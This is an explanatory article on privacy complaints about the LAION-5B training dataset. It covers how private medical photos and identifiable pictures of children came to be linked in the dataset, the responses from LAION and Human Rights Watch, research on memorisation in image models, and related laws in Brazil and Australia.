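# Privacy complaints about LAION-5B: medical photos and pictures of children

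## What is LAION-5B, and how does a private photo get into it?

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a short description of the image. The German nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released it in March 2022 as free training material for artificial intelligence (AI) models that connect pictures and words, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, but some of its links lead to photos that the people in them never meant strangers to see. In 2022, an artist who goes by Lapine found private medical photos of herself through it, and in 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported that it linked to identifiable pictures of children.

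LAION began in 2021 on a chat server for AI enthusiasts. One of its founders, the Hamburg high school teacher Christoph Schuhmann, had just seen OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. Gulf News reported that he feared a few companies would keep the technology and its training data to themselves, with "really bad effects for society". He and other unpaid volunteers set out to build a public alternative, and released LAION-400M, with 400 million entries, the same year. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, then offered to pay for computing power. In 2022 he launched Stability AI, which trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data and hired two of its researchers.

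Other generators also used LAION data. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the dataset, names Midjourney. *LAION-5B*, the paper by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) that introduced the dataset, reports that Google used part of the older LAION-400M to train Imagen. Nobody has a complete list of users, because anyone could download the files.

### How LAION built the list

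Suppose a physiotherapy practice keeps case notes for its own staff on a web page with no password. The page includes a photo of a patient, Jane Roe. The image file is named jane-roe-week6.jpg, and a receptionist has given it the alt text "Jane Roe, knee scar six weeks after surgery". Alt text is a description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors.

LAION started from Common Crawl instead of searching the web for such pages. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of around 3 billion pages roughly every month. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, may reach a page through a link on somebody else's site, and it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator can tell crawlers to stay away. The practice has no such file, so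 when a colleague's site links to the case notes, the crawler follows the link and adds the page to the archive.

LAION's software then searched the archive's metadata for images with alt text, copied each image's address and alt text, and estimated the language. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The software dropped pictures under 5 kilobytes, text under five characters, duplicates and suspiciously large files. Jane Roe's photo, which the software fetches from the practice's server at this stage, passes these filters.

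LAION accepted or rejected most image-text pairs based on their score from CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), *u*, and the text into another, *v*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of the more than 50 billion candidates, leaving just under 6 billion.

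Most pairs scored low, and many barely passed. Buschek and Thorp counted 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in the whole dataset, while 16% of all pairs, about 937 million, were within 0.01 of the cut-off and would have been removed if it had been that much higher. The test works against Jane Roe, because a plain, accurate caption makes her photo more likely to pass. If the receptionist had typed "IMG 2041", the pair would probably have failed.

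LAION discarded the pictures after scoring them and kept the addresses, texts and scores, according to LAION's *FAQ*. A copyright suit by the photographer Robert Kneschke leaves slight doubt about the deletion. Both sides agreed that LAION had downloaded his photo, but they disagreed about whether it had deleted the file afterwards. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the suit as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

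*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the release announcement, describes a second round of image downloads after the filtering. The team used these images to compute new CLIP embeddings (numerical representations), a search index, and scores for watermarks and unsafe content. LAION published the finished list on 31 March 2022. To train a model on it, users have to download the images again from the original sites, and LAION supplied a tool for this called img2dataset.

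### What one entry reveals

An entry is one row of the dataset. Jane Roe's might look like this, with invented values throughout:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Image address | the practice's domain, then /cases/jane-roe-week6.jpg |
| Caption (the alt text) | Jane Roe, knee scar six weeks after surgery |
| Width and height | 1024 × 768 |
| Similarity score | 0.31 |
| Probability of a watermark | 0.02 |
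| Probability of unsafe content | 0.10 |

The row shows, without anyone opening the link, that a woman called Jane Roe had knee surgery. Her name is in both the caption and the file name, and the domain points to the practice that treated her. The row doesn't include details visible only in the picture, such as her face and perhaps a tattoo or a hospital wristband with a date of birth.

An entry may also identify nobody by itself. If the file name were scan-0417.jpg and the caption "knee scar six weeks after surgery", only someone who opened the link and knew the patient's face would recognise her. How much an entry reveals depends on what somebody typed into a web page, usually without thinking about datasets.

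LAION did not publish only links. It also released 9 terabytes of embeddings alongside the list. Each embedding is derived from a picture, though it is not a picture itself. LAION's search site used the embeddings to find entries that resembled a text or an uploaded image. Someone with another photo of Jane Roe's knee could have searched with it and browsed the nearest matches without knowing her name. A later section discusses whether publishing links takes LAION outside European data protection law.

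### Why nothing in the process asks for consent

Each step tests something that a program can measure: whether a link leads to the page, whether robots.txt forbids the visit, whether alt text exists, how large the file is, and how well the words match the picture. No step checks whether Jane Roe agreed to the use of her photo. Only the website's operator has a say in whether the photo is collected, and in this example the operator does not know that the page is exposed. LAION filtered for illegal images and tagged likely pornography (about 3% of the images), but a photo of a knee scar is neither. Checking every image by hand was not feasible, since Buschek and Thorp calculate that one person viewing an image per second, in a normal working week, would need 781 years.

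*Appendix (LAION-5B)* contains LAION's datasheet, a standard questionnaire that dataset makers answer about their own work. In it, LAION said it had collected the data assuming that "any data found was intended to be shared freely", but conceded that some sites may have hosted confidential data in public. It reasoned that site owners consent to crawling through their robots.txt files, and added that the people in the photographs, whom it had not notified, might never have agreed to the upload.

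The same datasheet describes two ethics checks. The University of Washington's Human Subjects Division told the team that the work needed no review, because the data was public and the team did not intervene with the people depicted. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, found no serious ethical issues. The university's reasoning implies that data is public once a crawler can reach it. That is a reasonable working rule for most of the web, but it assumes that a leaked photo counts as public, which is in doubt.

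### What LAION warned about

Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset can contain links to photos of faces, medical images and other personal content. They argued that companies build closed datasets by much the same crawling, and that outsiders can't inspect those, whereas anyone could search LAION-5B for their own pictures and ask the hosting site to delete them. LAION also offered a form for removing links. Lapine's discovery gives the argument some support, but people still have to find their own photos and request their removal, and they first have to know that the search tool exists.

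LAION disclosed more in the datasheet than in the paper. It answered yes to the question of whether the dataset contains sensitive data, a category in which the questionnaire includes health records. It acknowledged that institutions with large collections of faces might identify people in the images, and that the captions might identify others. As an example of how somebody could misuse the dataset to identify people, it cited a research team that had already used LAION data to train a model on faces.

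LAION was even blunter about commercial use. Beaumont advised against using the dataset for "ready-to-go industrial products", the paper recommended academic use only, and the datasheet said models trained on the uncurated data should "under no circumstance" be put into production. But nothing enforced this advice. LAION released the list under the Creative Commons CC-BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use and which Beaumont described as posing "no particular restriction". Stability AI, one of the project's sponsors, built a commercial business on the data, and Schuhmann and colleagues presented Stable Diffusion as evidence of the dataset's value.

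### Four places where a photo can exist

Complaints about LAION-5B often conflate several things that different people control. Jane Roe's photo can exist in four places, and deleting it from one does not delete it from the others.

The leak happened at the **hosting site**, months or years before LAION was involved. The practice, or its hosting company, can take the file down, and after that nobody can download it from there. LAION's datasheet describes such a deletion as automatically removing the content from LAION-5B, but this is true only of the picture. The row stays in the list, with her name, her operation and a dead link.

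The LAION list contains a row that links to the photo, but not the photo itself. LAION can delete that row from the versions it controls, and people who download the corrected list will no longer find the photo through it. The photo stays on the practice's server, where other crawlers can still find it.

When a company or university downloads the images with img2dataset, it stores the photo on its own disks. By Beaumont's figures, one ordinary computer can download 100 million images in 20 hours, and ten can download the whole dataset in a week. Neither the medical practice nor LAION can delete these copies. LAION disclaims any collection that contains images, saying that other people must have assembled it.

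A model such as Stable Diffusion adjusts its internal numbers a little for each training image it processes. It does not keep the images as files, and usually no single picture can be recovered afterwards. Researchers call the exceptions memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how Stable Diffusion and Imagen were made to reproduce over a hundred training images almost exactly, some of them photos of identifiable people. In one case the prompt was just the person's name.

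A model is probably unlikely to memorise a photo like Jane Roe's if it appeared online only once. In *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, the Hugging Face page that documents an early version of the model, the developers report some memorisation of images that occur repeatedly in the training data, and say they took no extra steps to remove duplicates. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorised and 10 that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorised. These are a minute share of the training data, but they include only the cases that researchers found. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, beginning with the 2.3 billion pairs with English captions and moving on to images with high resolution or a high score for visual appeal. An entry in LAION-5B therefore does not prove that a given generator learned from the photo.

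### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 because it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online abuse, compared the images with databases of known CSAM and found many hundreds of matches. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected cases; LAION later cited 1,008 links that Thiel had validated. In its notice, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and stressed that its datasets offer only links, "with no images".

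LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) describes how it removed 2,236 links by comparing hashes, short fingerprints of files, with lists from child protection organisations, so that nobody at LAION had to open a suspect image. This method can only detect images that somebody has already found and registered. LAION had no such list for private photographs, only the links that Human Rights Watch had sent in, which it also removed. To access the new version, users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

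LAION urged everyone who still held the 2022 list to switch, but it cannot make them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the actual data. Old releases still circulate through torrents, a form of file sharing between private computers. LAION acknowledges that it cannot change these releases, which would still contain Jane Roe's row.

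## What did Lapine find, and how common are private medical images in LAION's data?

In September 2022 Lapine, a Californian who made art with AI image generators, uploaded a recent photo of her face to Have I Been Trained, a website that searched LAION-5B for matching pictures. The site returned two photos of her that her surgeon had taken in 2013, before and after a procedure on her face. Lapine had signed a consent form that allowed only her doctor to use the photos, and only privately. She posted the form on Twitter and gave a copy to Ars Technica, whose *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) is the main account of the case. She said the surgeon had died in 2018.

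Using records and photos that Lapine supplied, Ars Technica confirmed that the dataset linked to medical images of her. It did not establish how they got online or which site hosted them. Lapine suspects that somebody stole them from the practice's files after the surgeon died, and she compared their listing in the dataset to "receiving stolen property". She may be right, but a successor practice could also have uploaded them, or an unprotected server could have exposed them, as in Jane Roe's case. LAION's software would have treated the images the same way however they got online.

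The dataset did not link Lapine's name to the photos. That protected her from anyone searching by name, though Ars Technica noted that face search engines such as PimEyes make it easy to identify someone from a photo of their face. The missing name also made removal harder, because LAION's form for European privacy requests covered only photos that came with a name or similar details. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* concluded that a request from her would probably have failed. Lapine told Ars Technica she wanted a way for people to have an image removed "without sacrificing personal information".

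Nobody has shown that an image generator was trained on Lapine's two photos, though Ars Technica thought it likely that many patient photos had gone into commercial models.

### What LAION and Stability AI replied

A friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to get the photos out of the dataset. Romain Beaumont, the LAION engineer who had announced the dataset's release, replied that the best way to remove an image from the internet was to ask the hosting website to take it down, and that "We are not hosting any of these images." When someone asked about Stability AI's copy, he suggested compiling and distributing a list of unwanted image addresses so that people who train models "could decide to blacklist these samples". LAION did not answer Ars Technica's questions before publication.

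LAION promised more in its datasheet than Beaumont did. Schuhmann and colleagues, including Beaumont, wrote there that LAION could remove specific entries on request and that people could ask it to blacklist them. But in the same answer they ruled out any updates to LAION-5B, so it is unclear how a removal would have reached anyone who already had the list.

Spawning, the company behind the website Have I Been Trained, created something like Beaumont's shared blocklist. It collected requests to keep images out of future training and passed them to model developers. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that Stability AI promised to respect these requests when training Stable Diffusion 3. But only about 40,000 of the 80 million images came through the website. The rest came through platforms and large rights holders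 such as ArtStation and Shutterstock, which can submit whole catalogues at once. Patients have no such organisation acting for them. The registry also depends on developers choosing to honour it, according to the catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*.

A public blocklist of medical photos has a further drawback, because anyone could use the listed addresses to find them. Listing hashes instead would avoid this, since developers could check their own data against the list without learning any new addresses.

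Ars Technica also asked Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, whether the company could "un-train" Stable Diffusion. He replied that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, could already do this in a way "similar to doing a negative weight", which means pushing the model away from something it has learned. He gave no plan for doing so at the request of people like Lapine, and said the model did not recall its training data the way a database does. The following year's extraction experiments showed that it does occasionally reproduce a training picture.

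Suppressing something in a model is also weaker than removing it. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that models cannot fully forget a concept they have learned. In Lapine's case, it is hard to see which concept the developers would have suppressed, because her photos had no name attached.

### Does it help to ask the host?

Beaumont's advice has an advantage, because new downloads from that address stop only when the host deletes the photo. But someone who doesn't control the site has to find out who does and persuade them to delete it, which may be hopeless if a thief uploaded the photo.

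Copyright may not help either. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that whoever takes a picture usually owns the copyright. The copyright in Lapine's photos probably belongs to the surgeon or his heirs, so she might have no copyright claim to make to the host.

Hong and colleagues studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links and captions that another research team released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. CommonPool draws on the same web archive as LAION-5B and overlaps substantially with it. Their results show how much can remain after a host complies.

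One problem is that copies of an image can stay online after the original is deleted. The researchers found a military document showing a US social security number and traced it to a social media account in the name of the person concerned. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the linked copy. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* describes a related gap in robots.txt. If a second site links to a picture, a crawler that arrives from there never reads the first site's instructions. Spawning therefore argues that opt-outs should apply to the image's own address, which closes that gap but does not cover copies at other addresses.

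An image's entry can also stay in a dataset after the image is taken offline. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues tried to download a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million images. All of them had been available when CommonPool's creators built the list two years earlier, but 21.4% of the downloads failed. The list still contained the captions, addresses and other metadata for those 2.7 million images. In 19% of the failures the server had refused access, but some of those images opened normally when the researchers tried them by hand.

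Even after a host deletes a file, its old address in a dataset may sometimes lead to an archived copy. The researchers looked up 1,000 of the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, and found records for 21.3% of them. To remove her photos as thoroughly as possible, Lapine would have had to contact the host, any other site with a copy, the web archives and LAION, and she still could not have reached people who had already downloaded the photos.

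There is no public sign that LAION ever removed Lapine's entries. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still lists only the original Ars Technica report on its page for the case, *Incident 465*. Hong and colleagues described the case in 2025 without mentioning a removal. LAION may have removed the entries without announcing it, but the cleaned 2024 version of the dataset is not evidence that it did, because that clean-up targeted suspected child abuse material.

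### Search tools help patients and strangers alike

Lapine would probably never have known about the photos without a search tool. Have I Been Trained accepted either keywords or an uploaded picture, according to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*. Spawning built the site so that artists could "manage their style and likenesses". LAION's own search site worked in much the same way, and in January 2023 LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* announced a new search index that users could also download and run on their own machines.

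Such a tool also lets people search for pictures of someone else. Lapine's recent photo led to pictures from nine years earlier, and anyone else with a photo of her could have run the same search. The Decoder noted that even without a photo, typing in the name of a disease brought up images of people who had it. Hong and colleagues warn that hostile users can collect personal information this way.

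Most of the easy tools for searching the images have since disappeared. Willison wrote in a note in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, dated 20 December 2023, the day after LAION withdrew the dataset, that his search engine for 12 million of the images was no longer available. LAION's site was offline by the time of the CommonPool audit. The *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* entry describes Have I Been Trained as under maintenance, and the latest update it lists is from September 2025.

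The software still works, though. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can run LAION's search code locally, and Vespa's *Billion Scale Image Search* is a guide to building a search engine over the dataset's captions, addresses and embeddings. Schuhmann and colleagues put LAION's original index and the accompanying metadata at about 800 gigabytes each, which fits on a single large disk. Patients with only a web browser have therefore largely lost the means to look for their own pictures, though a programmer with an old copy can still look for other people's. Closing the sites probably stopped a lot of casual snooping, but it also undercut LAION's argument that an open dataset lets people check for their own pictures.

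### How many medical images are there?

While looking for Lapine's photos, Ars Technica found "thousands of similar patient medical record photos". It gave no method or exact count and said only that each "may have" a similarly doubtful status. This caution is warranted because some patients agree to appear in journal articles, charity campaigns or surgeons' advertising that is posted online. Neither Ars Technica nor The Decoder tried to separate such pictures from leaks.

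Lohanimit and colleagues systematically counted only one kind of image, pregnancy ultrasounds, in LAION-400M, the smaller list from 2021. These ultrasounds often have the patient's name, the hospital and the date printed on them. Searching with written descriptions missed a quarter of the ultrasounds in a test, and it also confused ultrasounds with pictures of babies and pregnant women. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, on 9,900 pictures, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds. It missed 4% of the ultrasounds in the test and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the other pictures.

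The classifier flagged 1,364 images in LAION-400M. Removing near-identical copies left 1,045, and inspection by hand reduced these to 833 unique images. To check whether the classifier was missing many pregnancy ultrasounds, the team took one million images from the dataset and found none among the 1,872 that it had narrowly rejected.

This comes to about two images per million. At the same rate, LAION-5B would contain around 12,000. This is only a rough estimate, because LAION-400M has only English captions and LAION-5B covers many languages.

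The team then used software to read any text in the 833 images and pick out names, places, dates or times, and phone numbers. The software detected at least one of these in 191 images (23%), more than one type in 86, and all four in 18. Two of the researchers checked its results by hand on 200 images. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of details in the images that the software found.

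| Type of detail | Detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 228 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Place | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Date or time | 299 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Phone number | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The software detected some names that weren't real and missed others that were, such as "Jessica". If the rates for names hold across all 833 images, about 141 of the 228 detected names are real, but the images contain about 400 names. The figure of 191 could therefore be too high or too low. The figure of 18 is even less certain, because a single false detection can be enough to put an image in that group.

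Many of the 833 images are not medical records in the ordinary sense. The largest group the researchers identified is 120 pictures of expectant parents. "Stock" is among the most common words in their captions, which suggests that many are agency photos with models. Another 67 images are baby shower invitations, and 33 show ultrasound machines. Clinical scans with the patient's details printed on them are a minority. The invitations tend to give the most complete personal information, including names, addresses and dates, but some may be stationery shop samples with invented details. Lohanimit and colleagues stress that "these are real individuals, with real pregnancies", but that can't be true of every image they counted.

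Even the real ultrasounds mostly differ from Lapine's photos, because parents often choose to post them. Lohanimit and colleagues still consider their use in training data a breach of privacy. They rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. A couple who announce a pregnancy to their friends don't expect to supply training data. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to much of what people post online, whereas Lapine complains that her photos should never have been online.

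The CommonPool audit covered personal information more broadly. In their 0.1% sample, Hong and colleagues searched the text inside images for words such as "resume" and could download 3,634 of the matches. Of these, 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They then searched for the people named, and counted a document only if at least three details, such as a job title or university, matched an online profile or news story. This left 168, from which they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images, a range they regard as a lower bound. Some of the documents disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

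CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people by having the download software blur faces automatically. Hong and colleagues tested this by running a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and a check by hand confirmed real human faces in 854. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is 100 to 119 million images with faces that the blurring missed entirely. Most of these faces are under 400 pixels in area (about 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise, but the researchers also found many clear ones. LAION-5B had no equivalent blurring, because its entries don't record where faces are.

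The audit's estimates are for CommonPool, not LAION-5B, and do not include a count of medical photos. Hong and colleagues did find a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They note that such pictures often come from news articles or blogs, and that the parents may well have agreed to their use there.

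## What did Human Rights Watch find, and what did removal achieve?

A small child can't search for their own face, as Lapine could. In 2024 Hye Jung Han, a children's rights and technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, examined a small part of LAION-5B and found links to identifiable photos of children. Human Rights Watch published her first results on 10 June, reporting 170 photos of children from at least 10 Brazilian states. On 3 July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported another 190, from every Australian state and territory.

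*AI models illegally training on real children* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes Han as saying that the realism of AI-generated fake sexual images (deepfakes) of Brazilian girls led her to the training data.

### What made the children identifiable

Some entries had a child's name in the caption or the image's URL, and many revealed when and where the photo was taken. One Brazilian entry gave two siblings' names and the hospital where the younger was born. An Australian entry gave two small boys' full names, their ages and their preschool, and Human Rights Watch could find nothing about them elsewhere online. Human Rights Watch did not say how many of the photos came with a name, so the totals are not counts of named children.

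Relatives had posted some of the pictures on family blogs and video-sharing sites. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. Han told Roytburg that the oldest dated from 1994, so some of these children are now adults. Many of the photos did not appear in an ordinary web search.

At least one picture came from a video that its creator had tried to keep from strangers. The picture shows two boys pulling faces, and the video, posted on YouTube, shows teenagers celebrating the end of their school exams. The creator had set it to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results but lets anyone with the link watch. Human Rights Watch believes the scraping broke YouTube's terms of service, which in most cases forbid collecting information that could identify a person. YouTube did not answer the organization's questions.

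The Australian photos include First Nations children, and some captions name the people a child belongs to, such as the Tiwi or the Warlpiri. In a small community, that alone may make the child much easier to find. Human Rights Watch was also concerned because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during mourning. A family can ask a website to respect this restriction, but has no practical way to ask everyone who downloaded the dataset.

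### What can fewer than 5,850 entries show?

In both reports, Human Rights Watch said it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 of its 5.85 billion entries. It concluded that its totals were probably a significant undercount. This is a safe conclusion, because it would be wrong only if Han had found nearly every identifiable Brazilian and Australian child in the dataset while reviewing so little of it.

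These numbers do not show how common such photos are in the whole dataset, though. Han almost certainly searched for pictures of children. If she had picked entries at random, each photo she found would stand for at least a million, and the 190 Australian photos would imply at least 190 million, an implausible seven or so for every person in Australia. Neither report explains how she searched, so nobody can tell whether she found most of the photos of this kind or a tiny share of them. Lohanimit and colleagues could estimate how common pregnancy ultrasounds are because they ran their classifier over all of LAION-400M.

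### Counts that do not match

Two later publications gave different figures. LAION included a log of its clean-up in the August 2024 announcement of Re-LAION-5B, and Human Rights Watch published *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* in September.

| Date (2024) | Source | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Human Rights Watch | 170 photos of Brazilian children |
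| 3 July | Human Rights Watch | 190 photos of Australian children |
| 30 August | LAION | 399 links, in two batches of 41 and 358 |
| September | Human Rights Watch | 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children |

The 720 children could all appear in the 360 photos, an average of two per photo, since some show siblings or groups. But Human Rights Watch did not say whether it recounted the same photos or added new ones.

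LAION's 399 links outnumber the photos by 39, perhaps because the same picture can appear in several entries. Neither batch of links matches the photo counts of 170 and 190. The number 358 is also given both for links and for Brazilian children. This could be a coincidence or a mix-up, and neither organisation has explained it.

LAION and Human Rights Watch also seem to disagree about what the links contained. LAION wrote that only some of the 399 links held private information about children, and that it could not confirm this for many others. It may have been looking for names and addresses, while Human Rights Watch was also concerned about recognisable faces. It is unclear what LAION inspected, because a disclaimer in the same announcement says its researchers do not inspect individual samples. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the links, and publishing those would expose the children.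 LAION still removed every match.

### What LAION replied

LAION replied on 1 June, before the first report came out. It confirmed that the photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim.

According to the Human Rights Watch report on Brazil, LAION also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet, and that this was the best protection against misuse. The heise online article *Human Rights Watch* repeated this to German readers. On 3 July Human Rights Watch corrected its report on Australia, replacing the paraphrase with LAION's own words. LAION had urged it to "reach out to the individuals or their guardians to encourage removing the content".

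The quotation is milder than the paraphrase. It is a request for Human Rights Watch to contact families, and it does not mention who is responsible. The paraphrase may be based on another part of the reply, and it remains in the Brazilian report.

Han rejected both forms of the idea, telling Roytburg that "the burden of responsibility should not be placed on children and parents". She added that parents should be able to share pictures with family and friends without fear of misuse.

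LAION's advice, like Beaumont's in Lapine's case, would stop new downloads if people followed it, but they often can't. A family may not know that a school or photographer put a picture online, and the creator of the unlisted video had already taken precautions.

LAION's spokesman, Nate Tyler, told Roytburg that deleting links from the dataset does not remove the images from the web. Han responded that the links themselves can identify children. She had asked LAION to keep children's data out of future datasets and to remove it regularly from the existing one. She said LAION had committed to neither, and Tyler did not directly address this.

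### Can a model reproduce these photos?

LAION's denial was too broad, because at least one model trained on its data could reproduce personal photos almost exactly. In the 2023 extraction experiment, Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and gave the model each image's caption 500 times, producing 175 million pictures. When many outputs for one caption were nearly identical, they suspected memorisation and compared the outputs with the original image. They found 94 copies with a strict numerical test and raised the total to 109 by checking by eye. More than half of the copies showed a recognisable person.

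However, it did so for only about 3 in every 10,000 of the images tried, which the researchers had chosen because they were heavily duplicated. A family photo that few people saw is more like the unusual pictures in their second test. They recovered none of 10,000 such pictures from Stable Diffusion, but 3 of 500 from Google's Imagen. Each of those three had appeared only once in the training data, so being unique does not guarantee that a photo is safe.

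Later research helps explain why copying is rare. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on small pictures of faces. The models learned to produce convincing new faces early in training and began to copy the originals only much later. Copying began later when the models had more training images. This suggests that a very large dataset partly protects a photo that appears once, although the experiments used far smaller models than commercial generators do.

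Once a model has memorised an image, suppressing it is difficult. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that disable the parts of a model thought to hold a memorised image. Small changes to the numerical form of the prompt made the model reproduce the image again. This supports Human Rights Watch's claim that current models can't forget what they have learned, at least for images they memorised.

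Human Rights Watch overstated the evidence in an August 2024 submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. It wrote that AI models can reproduce identical copies of training material, "including medical records and photos of real people", and cited the extraction experiment and Ars Technica's article about Lapine. But that article showed only that the dataset linked to medical photos, not that a model had reproduced one. Human Rights Watch also reported no attempt to make a model reproduce any of the children's pictures. A model might have memorised a few of them, especially any that appeared on many sites, but there is no evidence that one did.

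### Did the photos contribute to deepfakes?

A model trained on millions of pictures can learn what children look like and draw a child who doesn't exist, without being able to reproduce any particular photo. Human Rights Watch's concern about deepfakes is mainly about this general ability, so it would apply even if no model had memorised a photo.

Han told Roytburg that the photos she found "absolutely contributed" to realistic images of Brazilian children, including sexual ones. Photos of children as a whole plausibly did, but nobody has measured the effect of these few hundred, which must be tiny among billions of images. Some may not have been used to train Stable Diffusion, since its training began with English-captioned images and many of the Brazilian photos presumably had Portuguese captions.

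In the reports, at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne reported sexual deepfakes of themselves, based on photos from their social media profiles. Human Rights Watch did not identify the tools used or show that anyone had trained them on LAION-5B. Deleting the girls' pictures from a training set would not have prevented these deepfakes, because the faces came from the profile photos and the AI tools generated the rest.

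There is better evidence that people have abused LAION-trained models in general. Roytburg recounts an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that users of Civitai, an image generation platform that relied on LAION-5B, had asked for and received sexualised images of young girls. This connects the dataset as a whole to the harm, but not the particular photos that Han found. Human Rights Watch blurred this distinction in September when it said those photos had been "used to train AI models used to create sexually explicit deepfakes of other children".

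People also take pictures directly from school websites. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, received over 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that used images from official school websites and social media to target schools and their staff. In July the regulator urged schools to review how they share photos.

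### What removal changed

LAION had already withdrawn the whole list after the Stanford finding, so removing the children's photos meant leaving their links out of the replacement. On 16 August 2024, Human Rights Watch was still waiting for LAION to confirm that it had left them out. After LAION released the replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August, Human Rights Watch verified that the photos it had reported were gone.

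People with old copies can make the same correction without downloading the whole new list. LAION suggests that they compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B's metadata and delete any entries missing from the new version. Tens of millions of entries differ, most of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few hundred links Han reported. This avoids the main danger of a public blocklist, but deleting the entries is voluntary.

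Human Rights Watch called the removal proof that it is possible to take children's personal data out of AI training datasets. That is true for links that somebody has already found, but finding them is the hard part, and LAION described no filter that would detect identifiable children in the rest of the list. Most of the photos that Han never looked at are presumably still there. The removal also doesn't change models trained on the old list. The next section covers whether someone could legally demand erasure from a model.

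LAION repeated its argument that anyone can inspect an open dataset and report problems. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could do this research only because the dataset was open, and that AI companies' private datasets go unexamined. Han's work is good evidence for LAION's argument, but openness only made the check possible. It took a researcher from a large campaign group to find a few hundred photos, more than two years after LAION released the list.

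### What Brazil and Australia have enacted

Human Rights Watch asked both governments to ban the scraping of children's personal data into AI systems and the digital copying of children's likenesses without consent. It also wanted harmed children to be able to seek redress. Han told Roytburg that Brazilian law already prohibited processing a child's data without a guardian's consent, but Human Rights Watch considered the country's protections too weak.

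Brazil's data protection authority acted first, but against Meta rather than LAION. On 2 July 2024 it issued a preliminary ban on Meta's use of Brazilian users' data to train AI. Human Rights Watch noted that two of the authority's arguments reflected recommendations the group had made. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan.

Brazil then passed a broader law on children's online safety, the Digital ECA, in September 2025. It took effect on 17 March 2026, according to *ECA Digital*, a guide from ANPD, the data protection authority. The law covers digital services aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, and Future of Privacy Forum expects it to apply wherever the provider operates (*Brazil's Digital ECA*, 2025). Demarest's *Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents* (2026) lists restrictions on collecting and processing minors'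 data among the law's main obligations. A decree published on 18 March created a national policy on children's rights in the digital environment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil Regulates the Children and Adolescents Online Safety Act (Digital ECA)*. Human Rights Watch had asked for such a policy in 2024.

The Brazilian law could well cover an image generator that teenagers use, but probably not a list of links for AI researchers, since children are unlikely to use it. The law therefore probably falls short of the ban on scraping that Human Rights Watch wanted.

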